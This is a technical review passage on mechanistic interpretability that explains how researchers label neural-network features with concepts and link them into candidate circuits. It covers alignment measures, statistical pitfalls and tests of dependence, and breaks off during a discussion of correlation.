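# Identifying computational circuits in neural networks from connected groups of aligned features

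## Neurons, features, concepts and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a trained neural network does by studying how its internal parts work. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned in training, so no programmer wrote down the steps it follows. Researchers therefore look for parts that respond to something recognisable, such as wheels in photographs, and then for the connections through which some parts feed others. A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out an identifiable part of the network's computation.

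One family of methods automates the search for circuits by labeling a network's neurons (or other internal variables) with concepts, linking those that are connected in the network and close in meaning, and reporting each linked group as a circuit. A program can search a whole network this way, while a person can study only a handful of neurons. It is much harder to establish whether the members of a group compute anything together, and the difficulty starts with what a neuron is.

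### Units in image models and language models

A convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, processes a picture in layers. The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid it receives. At every position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. For filter $k$ in layer $l$ at position $p$, the result is

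$$a^{(l)}_k(p)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{\delta}W_{k,c}(\delta)\,a^{(l-1)}_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the outputs of the previous layer, $\delta$ over the positions inside the filter, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. One filter thus produces a map with a number for every position, high wherever its pattern occurs. Such an output channel, with its whole map, is a *unit* (or neuron) of an image model, and the numbers in the map are its *activations*. The connection between two units in adjacent layers is a small grid of weights, so it also carries information about where one pattern should lie relative to another.

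Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it: an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, treat the stream as a running total, which after layer $l$ stands at

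$$\mathbf s_l=\mathbf s_{l-1}+\mathbf u_l+\mathbf v_l$$

where $\mathbf u_l$ is what the attention block adds and $\mathbf v_l$ what the MLP adds. Inside the MLP sits a wide row of hidden values, and a unit of a language model is one of these hidden coordinates, with one activation per token. Its effect on the stream has a simple form. The unit adds a fixed vector, scaled up or down by its activation.

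Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a unit adds in an early layer stays available to all later layers. Two units many layers apart can therefore interact directly, whereas in a plain convolutional network a signal has to pass through every layer in between. Being connected is thus a much weaker condition in a transformer, where almost any earlier unit has some path to almost any later one.

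### Directions, features and concepts

The activations of all units in a layer form a vector $\mathbf a$. A *direction* is a weighted combination of those units, and its value on a given input is the weighted sum $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a$. A single unit is the simplest direction, with weight one on itself and zero on every other unit. In *Zoom In*, the essay that shaped much of this research, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature broadly as a scalar function of the input and look for features among directions, often single units. Here, a *feature* is any unit, direction or output of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) that researchers treat as one meaningful variable of the network.

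A *concept* is a human category, such as "dog", that researchers specify with labelled examples, a set of inputs or a description. A feature is *aligned* with a concept when its activity matches the concept better than a stated threshold on one of several measures.

Alignment of this sort concerns the inputs that activate a feature, and these do not always indicate how the feature affects the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, that pushes the output towards the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the unit fires does not mention John. A method that links features by such descriptions would put this unit under the wrong heading, or at least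 under one that does not indicate its effect on the output.

Some useful directions don't stand for a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered well towards a separate task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that adding more of a direction doesn't always produce more of the same concept. Hewitt built the vectors on purpose, though, so they don't show that a model's ordinary features behave this way.

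### Why one unit may carry several meanings

A unit is *polysemantic* when it responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known case is a unit in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues used for most of their early work. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the response isn't explained by a subtle visual property that all three share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

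This is a serious problem for interpreting connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Labels make the problem worse because they usually name only one of a unit's meanings. If we label the cat-and-car unit "cat", a linking method will join it to dog and fur units in the next layer, even if the car signal is what matters there.

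The usual explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. A layer with $n$ units can have only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Features interfere with each other only slightly if few are active at once. Each unit then takes part in many directions, so it looks polysemantic.

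Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off unit and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A correctly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If the unit fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. Training on this loss therefore favours the polysemantic unit.

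### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a layer after the main model is finished. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Bricken and colleagues compute the value of feature $i$ for an activation vector $\mathbf x$ as

$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_d)+\mathbf b_e\big)_i$$

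and rebuild the vector as $\mathbf x\approx \mathbf b_d+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$, where $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf b_d$ and $\mathbf b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The penalty drives most of them to zero on any given input. Their main example turns a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features, learned from 8 billion activation vectors, and many of those features respond to something far more specific than the units do.

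The SAE's training objective doesn't account for how the main model later uses the activations. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on its interpretation. Until someone makes that check, an SAE feature is a regularity in the activations that the model may or may not use. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Arora and colleagues list problems that include error terms nobody can interpret and features that split into narrower ones or absorb one another.

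### The return to single units

The case against single units weakened considerably during 2026. Much of the new evidence comes from *ablation*, which means overwriting a feature's value, for instance with zero or an average, and letting the rest of the network run as before. The change in the output indicates how much the network depended on that value.

Arora and colleagues looked for the units that produce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as its preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 hidden units were enough to keep that preference almost intact when the researchers set all the others to their average activations, and SAE features did no better. They attribute much of the earlier pessimism about such units to comparisons that used the MLP's output, where no coordinate is special, instead of the hidden values, where the nonlinear function acts on each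 coordinate separately. Switching to the hidden values was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of units have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. In the more cautious companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that short written descriptions predict whether a unit will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, though the comparison is with random text, which makes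 the test easy. They accept that some units are truly polysemantic. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

Many units may still matter despite that last result. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models must keep if loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A group of ten or twenty units is a tiny fraction of the units these models must keep.

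Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that some of these findings could be reconciled if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the hidden units. The question is still open. For now, single units in recent language models often seem to represent meaning reasonably well, and units in older image models seem to do so less well. Anyone who labels units should check for second meanings.

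### The circuit idea of 2020

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic elements of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights join features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

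In their car example, a unit in one of the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars. It takes input from wheel detectors and window detectors in earlier layers, with weights that depend on position. Wheels excite the car unit when they appear in the lower part of the region it covers, and windows excite it when they appear in the upper part. The weights thus describe a crude but sensible procedure for recognising a car, and they lead to the prediction that a picture with the wheels above the windows should excite the unit less.

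In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs. The 2020 essay introduced the word "superposition" for this pattern. Cammarata has since withdrawn that interpretation, arguing that no later part of the network reads the combination back out. The correction does not affect the account of how wheels and windows feed into the car unit.

Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. For units that detect curves, they set all the weights by hand, following their theory of how the detection works, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

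The essay's glossary defines a circuit much more loosely, as a subgraph of the network with features as nodes and weights as links between features in adjacent layers. Read literally, this definition counts any handful of units from neighbouring layers as a circuit, whether or not they perform any function. Arora and colleagues use a narrower definition, a sparse subgraph of the computation that underlies the model's behaviour on a specific task. A method that finds circuits only in the loose sense can therefore get credit for finding them in the strict sense. A connected set of aligned features that nobody has yet shown to compute anything together is better described as a *candidate group*, although many papers call it a circuit.

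### What a label cannot establish

Labelling features and linking those with similar labels always produces groups, even if the labels have nothing to do with what the network learned. If every unit in two adjacent layers of 500 units each is randomly given one of 100 labels, about 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs that span the layers will share a label. Linking those pairs produces roughly 100 groups of about ten units, each with a coherent theme. Each group is also connected in the network, because nearly every pair of units in adjacent layers has some nonzero weight between them.

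Real feature labels are better than labels assigned at random, but they can still make a meaningless group look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found "significant" brain responses because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues collect similar cases from AI research, where sparse autoencoders, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and even some causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing to explain. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For a candidate group, the obvious alternative is that a comparable group picked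 at random would look just as good.

The tests needed depend on what someone claims about the group. The weakest claim is that its members share a meaning. Accurate labels can support this claim, but it doesn't describe how the network works. For example, a unit for car wheels and a unit for bicycle wheels may share a meaning but never affect each other.

A stronger claim is that a group's features influence one another, so that changing an earlier feature changes a later one. Evidence for this has to come from the weights or from interventions, since two features can rise and fall together just because they respond to the same part of the input. Features can also influence each other without sharing a meaning, as when a car signal feeds into dog detectors.

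The strongest claim is that the members together do a job the network relies on. In the car example, this would mean that the network uses the wheel, window and car units together to recognize cars, and that ablating them makes the classifier worse at cars in particular. Units can share a meaning and strongly influence one another without doing such a job, since later layers may not use the group's output or may get the same information by another route. Even a clear drop in performance after ablation can be misleading, because the group may contain one important unit and nine that contribute little, or because removing any ten equally active units may do just as much harm.

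## When a feature is aligned with a concept

To label a feature, researchers compare where it fires with where a concept is present. Different ways of making this comparison sometimes give the same feature quite different labels, so the choice of method affects which groups a linking method will find later.

### Comparing two masks

Suppose annotators have marked every pixel that shows a dog in a large set of photographs. Their marks form a mask $L_c$, which is true wherever the concept $c$ is visible. A feature's activations vary in strength, so researchers choose a cut-off above which the feature counts as firing. The positions above the cut-off form a second mask, $M_d$, for the feature $d$. The feature's activation map usually has a lower resolution than the photograph, so researchers rescale one mask to fit the other before comparing them.

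Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use three measures of the match, each of which counts positions over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M_d\wedge L_c|}{|M_d\vee L_c|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|M_d\wedge L_c|}{|M_d|+|L_c|},\qquad \mathrm{recall}=\frac{|M_d\wedge L_c|}{|L_c|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of positions in both masks by the number in at least one. Recall is the share of the concept's positions at which the feature fires. Precision is the share of the feature's firing positions that show the concept.

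If a concept is present at 100 of 10,000 positions and a feature fires on 50, with an overlap of 30, then the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25, F1 is 60/150 = 0.40 and recall is 30/100 = 0.30. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU because it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. A feature that fired on 50 positions at random would have an expected recall of 50/10,000 = 0.005 and an IoU of around 0.003. The observed recall and IoU are far above chance, although they look low on a scale from zero to one.

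Recall means little unless we know how often the feature fires. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labels 64 units of an image classifier and confirms a label if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the unit. Half of the labels pass. The unit labelled "snowy mountain" responds to 95% of new images of snowy mountains, but also to 53% of images that show something else, so its chance level is about one half.

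Massidda and Bacciu avoid that problem by setting each unit's cut-off so that it fires at 0.5% of positions. This creates a ceiling, though. If a concept covers a share $\pi_c$ of all positions, the overlap can't exceed 0.005 of them, and therefore

$$\mathrm{recall}\le\frac{0.005}{\pi_c}$$

Massidda and Bacciu count a unit as aligned with a concept when recall exceeds 0.2, which rules out any concept that covers more than 2.5% of positions, however well the unit tracks it. Their threshold for IoU is 0.04, which a concept can reach only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of positions. They note that the two thresholds yield similar numbers of aligned concepts, but one can still be stricter than the other for a particular concept.

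The argument for recall is that many units are polysemantic. If a unit responds to five unrelated concepts, each accounts for only part of its firing, so IoU is low for all five even if the unit fires on every instance of them. Recall can still be high for each concept.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a reason for caution. Imagine a unit that fires for pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The candidate labels score as follows:

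| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from the narrower "dog" and "cat", and precision can't separate it from the broader "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit; the table follows Massidda and Bacciu.)

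They turned the example into two tests of 18 measures. One test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds wrong labels until there are twice as many. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. IoU, F1, ordinary correlation and two others passed. Recall fell for only 46% of real units when half the labels were missing, and precision never fell when labels were added. The researchers also used units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, to check whether each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. The gap between the measures was smaller here. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, recall 0.80 and precision 0.67. Recall is therefore reasonable for finding candidate labels, but it needs a second measure to catch labels that are too narrow.

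### Network Dissection and the rotation test

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison for whole networks. They merged several annotated image collections into a dataset called Broden, whose concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they set the cut-off at the top 0.5% of its activations, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and computed its IoU with each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector if its highest IoU exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the highest-scoring concept.

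This threshold is low. A unit and a concept that each cover 0.5% of positions meet it if they share just under 8% of the positions each covers. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare with one another. They also asked people to judge the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels written by people.

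Bau and colleagues used a rotation test to check whether single units are the right things to label. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which gave 256 new directions, each a mixture of all the units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell less with smaller rotations. This is evidence against a common view at the time, that a random mixture of units would be just as interpretable as a single unit. The rotated layer contains the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation by multiplying by $Q^{\top}$, so the loss of labels doesn't come from any change in how well the network can classify.

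This result is good evidence that training aligned some concepts with individual units in that network. However, random directions are a weak baseline, so the test doesn't rule out that some well-chosen direction matches a concept better than any unit does.

### Directions learned by a classifier

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for such a direction by training a classifier, in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A user collects example images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the sets apart. The direction for "striped" is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

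The user needs no pixel masks and can test any concept that a few dozen pictures can illustrate. However, the procedure always returns a direction, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields one. In a layer with thousands of activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate thirty images from thirty others perfectly, whatever they show, so success on the training images is no evidence of alignment. Even a meaningful direction may capture something narrower than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

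Massidda and Bacciu instead learn directions from masks. For each concept and layer, they choose the weights that best predict the mask position by position, then compute F1 on held-out images, where a direction that had only memorised its training examples would score badly. In related work, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, train small classifiers that map a network's internal state to the concepts of an ontology, a formal system of concepts and their relations.

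### Labels passed up a taxonomy

Broden has masks for "dog" and "cat" but none for "animal", so Network Dissection can't call a unit an animal detector. Massidda and Bacciu fill such gaps with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind: a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and a carnivore is an animal. Every position that shows a dog also shows an animal, so "animal" can inherit the masks of everything below it:

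$$L_{\text{animal}}=L_{\text{dog}}\vee L_{\text{cat}}\vee\dots$$

Letting concepts inherit masks from the annotations below them raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177. In AlexNet, inherited concepts made up more than half of the concepts that aligned by IoU, even at low thresholds. An inherited mask is only as complete as the annotations below it. If nobody marked the horses, a unit's activations on horses will look like errors when the unit is compared with the concept "animal".

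IoU and recall score these broader concepts differently. Suppose dogs and cats cover 50 positions each, and a feature fires on 25 dog positions and 25 cat positions. Recall is 0.5 for "dog", "cat" and "animal". IoU is 0.33 for "dog" and "cat" but 0.5 for "animal". When the narrower masks don't overlap, recall for the broader concept is a weighted average of the narrower concepts' recalls, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

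Unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, another scene classifier, shows how far apart the measures can be. These are its five best labels by each measure, as Massidda and Bacciu report them:

| By IoU | Score | By recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
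| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

The lists have no label in common. With the usual thresholds, IoU gives the unit one label, "house", while recall gives it at least five. The recall for "bandstand" is 126 times the chance level of 0.005, so the match is probably not due to chance. But the IoU for "bandstand" must be below 0.021, or it would appear in the left-hand list. Since the unit fires at 0.5% of positions, bandstands must then cover less than 0.02% of positions and account for at most about 2% of the unit's firing. "Bandstand" correctly names something that activates the unit, but would be misleading as a summary of it. A better description might be "small roofed structures", which is in neither list.

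### Concepts without a list of labels

A method that uses a fixed list of concepts can find only the concepts on that list. One alternative is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most and use that set to represent the concept. A person can then name what the inputs have in common, or a program can compare the sets for two features without naming either concept.

Such a set always fits the feature, because its inputs were chosen by how strongly they activate the feature, but it covers only the top of the feature's range. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a label describes the top inputs measures only precision. For the pet unit, all of those pictures would also fit the label "animal", and nobody has checked whether the unit responds to bears.

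For language models, researchers now mostly have another model write the label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this work in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and trace the usual method to a 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. That project's researchers collected text that strongly activated each unit and had GPT-4 write a short description of the unit. They then gave a second model only the description and some text, and had it predict the unit's activation at every token. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

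Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units scored at least 0.8. Polysemantic units explain some of this, since one phrase can't cover several unrelated meanings. Feldhus and Kopf also note that written descriptions tend to be too broad, and that they change with the prompt and the model that writes them.

Choosing better examples may improve a feature's description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes text from across a feature's activation range, including text that doesn't activate it. To check a description, a model sorts 50 more documents by how strongly each should activate the feature. A description that fits only the strongest activations would do poorly on this test.

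### How reliable written descriptions are

The scores given to feature descriptions can be unreliable. In a popular test called fuzzing, a language model sees a description and short passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for 500 sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 small. Passages where the feature did not fire had 3.6 marks on average, and passages where it fired had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models, which were given the descriptions, reached 0.838.

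Chen told the counting rule how many marks the silent passages carried, but a rule without that hint still beat the language models on 500 further features, by 0.902 to 0.844. A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a description is right, though Chen didn't find that published rankings of sparse autoencoders are wrong.

Chen also ran a fairer test, on passages cut at random points. For 49 features, predictions made from each feature's own description had an average correlation of 0.331 with its activations. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, the average correlation dropped to 0.013. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but they leave most of the variation in activity unexplained.

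Reliability also varies between features. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points find partly different features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that recur across such runs are about 4.5 times as likely to have a description with a perfect detection score as features that don't. Descriptions of features that don't recur often mention letter patterns, capitalisation or punctuation, while descriptions of those that do more often concern how words work in context. A linking method that relies on descriptions could therefore drop features that don't recur.

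The biggest risk in linking features by their descriptions is labels that are too broad. If ten features are all labeled "scientific text", they will look related even if one responds to chemical formulas and another to citations.

### Labels that fit by chance

Comparing 256 units with 1,197 concepts means testing 306,432 pairs. Even if no unit were related to any concept, about 15,000 pairs would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Reporting only each unit's best label makes this worse, because the highest of more than a thousand scores can look good by chance.

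Rare concepts are the most likely to match a feature by chance. Suppose a concept appears at 5 of 10,000 positions and a feature fires at 50 random ones. A single overlap gives a recall of 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 2.5%. Among 1,000 such concepts, around 25 would reach that recall by chance. Real datasets contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels of one object are far from independent, so the number of separate images matters more than the number of pixels. Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images.

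Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large the errors can get. If researchers try $|C|$ concepts on independent examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ no measured recall is off by more than

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples that show the concept. With 1,197 concepts, 100 examples of each and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.23. That is more than the whole threshold of 0.2. The bound is a worst case, and typical errors are smaller, but the simulations that Yan and colleagues ran agree about where the trouble lies. For a concept present in one input out of a thousand, recall was much less accurate than IoU or precision.

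They also suggest testing whether a label is stable by resampling the images 100 times with replacement, finding the unit's best label each time, and keeping the smallest set of labels that covers 95 of the 100 results. The label "dog" is dependable if it comes up almost every time. If the results vary among "dog", "fur" and "carpet", a linking method should treat all three as possible.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) was early to attach a significance test to each label. Its method, INVERT, computes the probability that a unit responds more strongly to an image that shows the concept than to one that doesn't. This probability is called the AUC, and a value of 0.5 means chance. The AUC corresponds to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so every label comes with a p-value. A deliberately poor label for one unit had a p-value of 0.35,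 while INVERT's own labels for that unit were all below 0.005. INVERT was also tested on output units, whose correct labels are known. In a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, it named 73% of them correctly, compared with 19% for Network Dissection, which had to use masks made from rough bounding boxes.

The p-value applies to a single comparison, but INVERT reports the best of many. With 50,000 images in 1,000 classes of 50, a unit that responded at random would have a best label with an AUC of roughly 0.63 and a p-value near 0.001, which would pass easily. INVERT's labels for one ResNet-18 unit have AUCs between 0.82 and 0.96, much too high to be due to chance, so the lack of a correction for multiple comparisons matters mainly for weak labels. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) also criticizes INVERT for testing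 each unit separately and not correcting for the number of tests.

A study that corrects for multiple comparisons finds far fewer clear labels. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined TabPFN, a model for tables of data, on four hospital prediction tasks, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. They searched all pairs of units and codes for the pair with the best combination of strong and selective association, then multiplied its p-value to account for the number of pairs searched. The best pair was significant in two tasks. In the other two, the corrected p-values were 0.89 and 1.00, so even the best match in the network was indistinguishable from chance on this test. The test is conservative and uses only the rank of each association, not its size, so it may miss real labels.

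A statistically significant label can still describe a feature poorly if the list of concepts lacks the right one. Bykov and colleagues found a unit in ResNet-18 whose best label was "African chameleon". When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, the best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The first label had passed its significance test and reflected a real association, but the original list had no concept for Chinese text.

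### Representing a concept and using it

Even a correct label doesn't show how the rest of the network uses a feature, as with the "John" unit in Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar case with 140 features, selected because they distinguish summaries that a language model scored high from those it scored low. Only a few of the features' published descriptions concern writing quality, while most concern other things, such as numbers and code. Either the descriptions miss what the features do in this task, or the features only happen to vary with the scores.

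One remedy is to describe a feature's effects as well as its causes. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites evidence that descriptions improve when they are based on both the text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes.

TCAV measures the effect directly. Let $h_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ as a function of the activations $\mathbf a$ in some layer, and let $\mathbf v_c$ be the direction for concept $c$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept on one input is

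$$S=\nabla h_k(\mathbf a)\cdot\mathbf v_c$$

which is the rate at which the class score changes if we push the activations slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. For zebras and stripes, it would be the share of zebra pictures that the network would score as more zebra-like after such a push. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues retrain the direction about 500 times with new random images and reject the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5. A very slight influence counts as much as a strong one, however, because only the sign of $S$ enters the score.

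The hierarchical-testing study analyzes a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences, and scores each unit in two ways to separate what the unit detects from how much the model relies on it. The unit's activation reflects the first, and a relevance score, computed by tracing the model's prediction back through the layers, reflects the second. For each kind of score, the method arranges correlated units in a tree and tests whether a cluster carries information about the outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests smaller clusters only when the larger one containing them passes, which controls the chance of any false finding in a layer. A unit that duplicates others can fail such a test even though the model uses it.

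It is easiest to show that a network uses a unit when the unit is near the output. In ResNet-18, each unit in the last layer before the output affects each class score through a single weight. The "Chinese text" unit has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton". When Bykov and colleagues split the explanation of the network's output for a picture of a watermarked box into contributions from single units, this unit's contribution lay entirely on the watermark. A unit in an earlier layer affects the output through many other units, so no single weight can show whether the network uses it.

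## Two conditions for linking features: dependence and relatedness

To group aligned features into candidate groups, a method needs a rule for linking pairs. Most rules require that the later feature depends on the earlier one and that their concepts are close in meaning. Massidda and Bacciu use about the simplest rule of this kind. They link two directions if one comes before the other in the network and their concepts are similar enough. They then report each connected component with more than one member as a circuit.

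Both conditions can be defined in several ways. Dependence can mean anything from a position in the architecture to the measured effect of switching a feature off. Closeness in meaning can be based on a taxonomy, shared images or a language model's judgement. The same pair of features can meet a condition under one definition and fail it under another, so these choices determine much of what a method finds.

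### Five tests of dependence

Let $f$ be a feature, $g$ a feature in a later layer, and $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ their values on an input $x$. Researchers use five main tests of whether $g$ depends on $f$, ranging from facts about the architecture up to the effects of changing $f$. This order is only rough, because a pair can pass a higher test and fail a lower one.

The weakest condition is precedence, which requires $f$ to be in an earlier layer than $g$ ($l_f<l_g$). It gives each link a direction but excludes few pairs. In a network of $L$ equally wide layers, only pairs within a single layer fail, about $1/L$ of the total. In GPT-2 small, for which researchers have trained SAEs with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, about 92% of the 43 billion possible pairs pass.

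The wiring also rules out few of the remaining pairs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that any component in a transformer can influence any later one. Massidda and Bacciu's results are consistent with this, since their aligned directions merge into one fully connected graph when they set a low similarity threshold. Their rule therefore selects pairs almost entirely by relatedness.

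A weight between the two features is the next rung. For units in adjacent layers, it is the entry $W_{gf}$ of the weight matrix, or a small grid of such entries in a convolutional network. For directions $\mathbf w_f$ and $\mathbf w_g$, it is $\mathbf w_g^{\top}W\,\mathbf w_f$. For SAE features, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use

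$$M_{gf}=\mathbf e_g\cdot\mathbf d_f$$

where $\mathbf d_f$ is the direction that belongs to $f$, and $\mathbf e_g$ holds the weights from which the next layer's SAE computes $g$.

Weights can be analyzed without data, which takes little compute, but they show only how features could affect each other. Kaneko and colleagues call $M$ a summary of potential coupling because it leaves out the constants and the selection of active features. Their SAEs keep only the 32 highest values on each token, so $f$ may raise $g$'s value without ever making $g$ active. With ordinary SAEs, $M$ also leaves out how the attention and MLP blocks between the two layers process $f$. The size of a weight also means little on its own, because its effect depends on how large the unit's activation gets. A weight of 2 on a unit that never exceeds 1 adds at most 2, while a weight of 0.1 on a unit that reaches 50 adds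 5.

The third test asks whether the two features rise and fall together over many inputs. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

$$r(f,g)=\frac{\mathrm E[fg]-\mathrm E[f]\,\mathrm E[g]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g}$$

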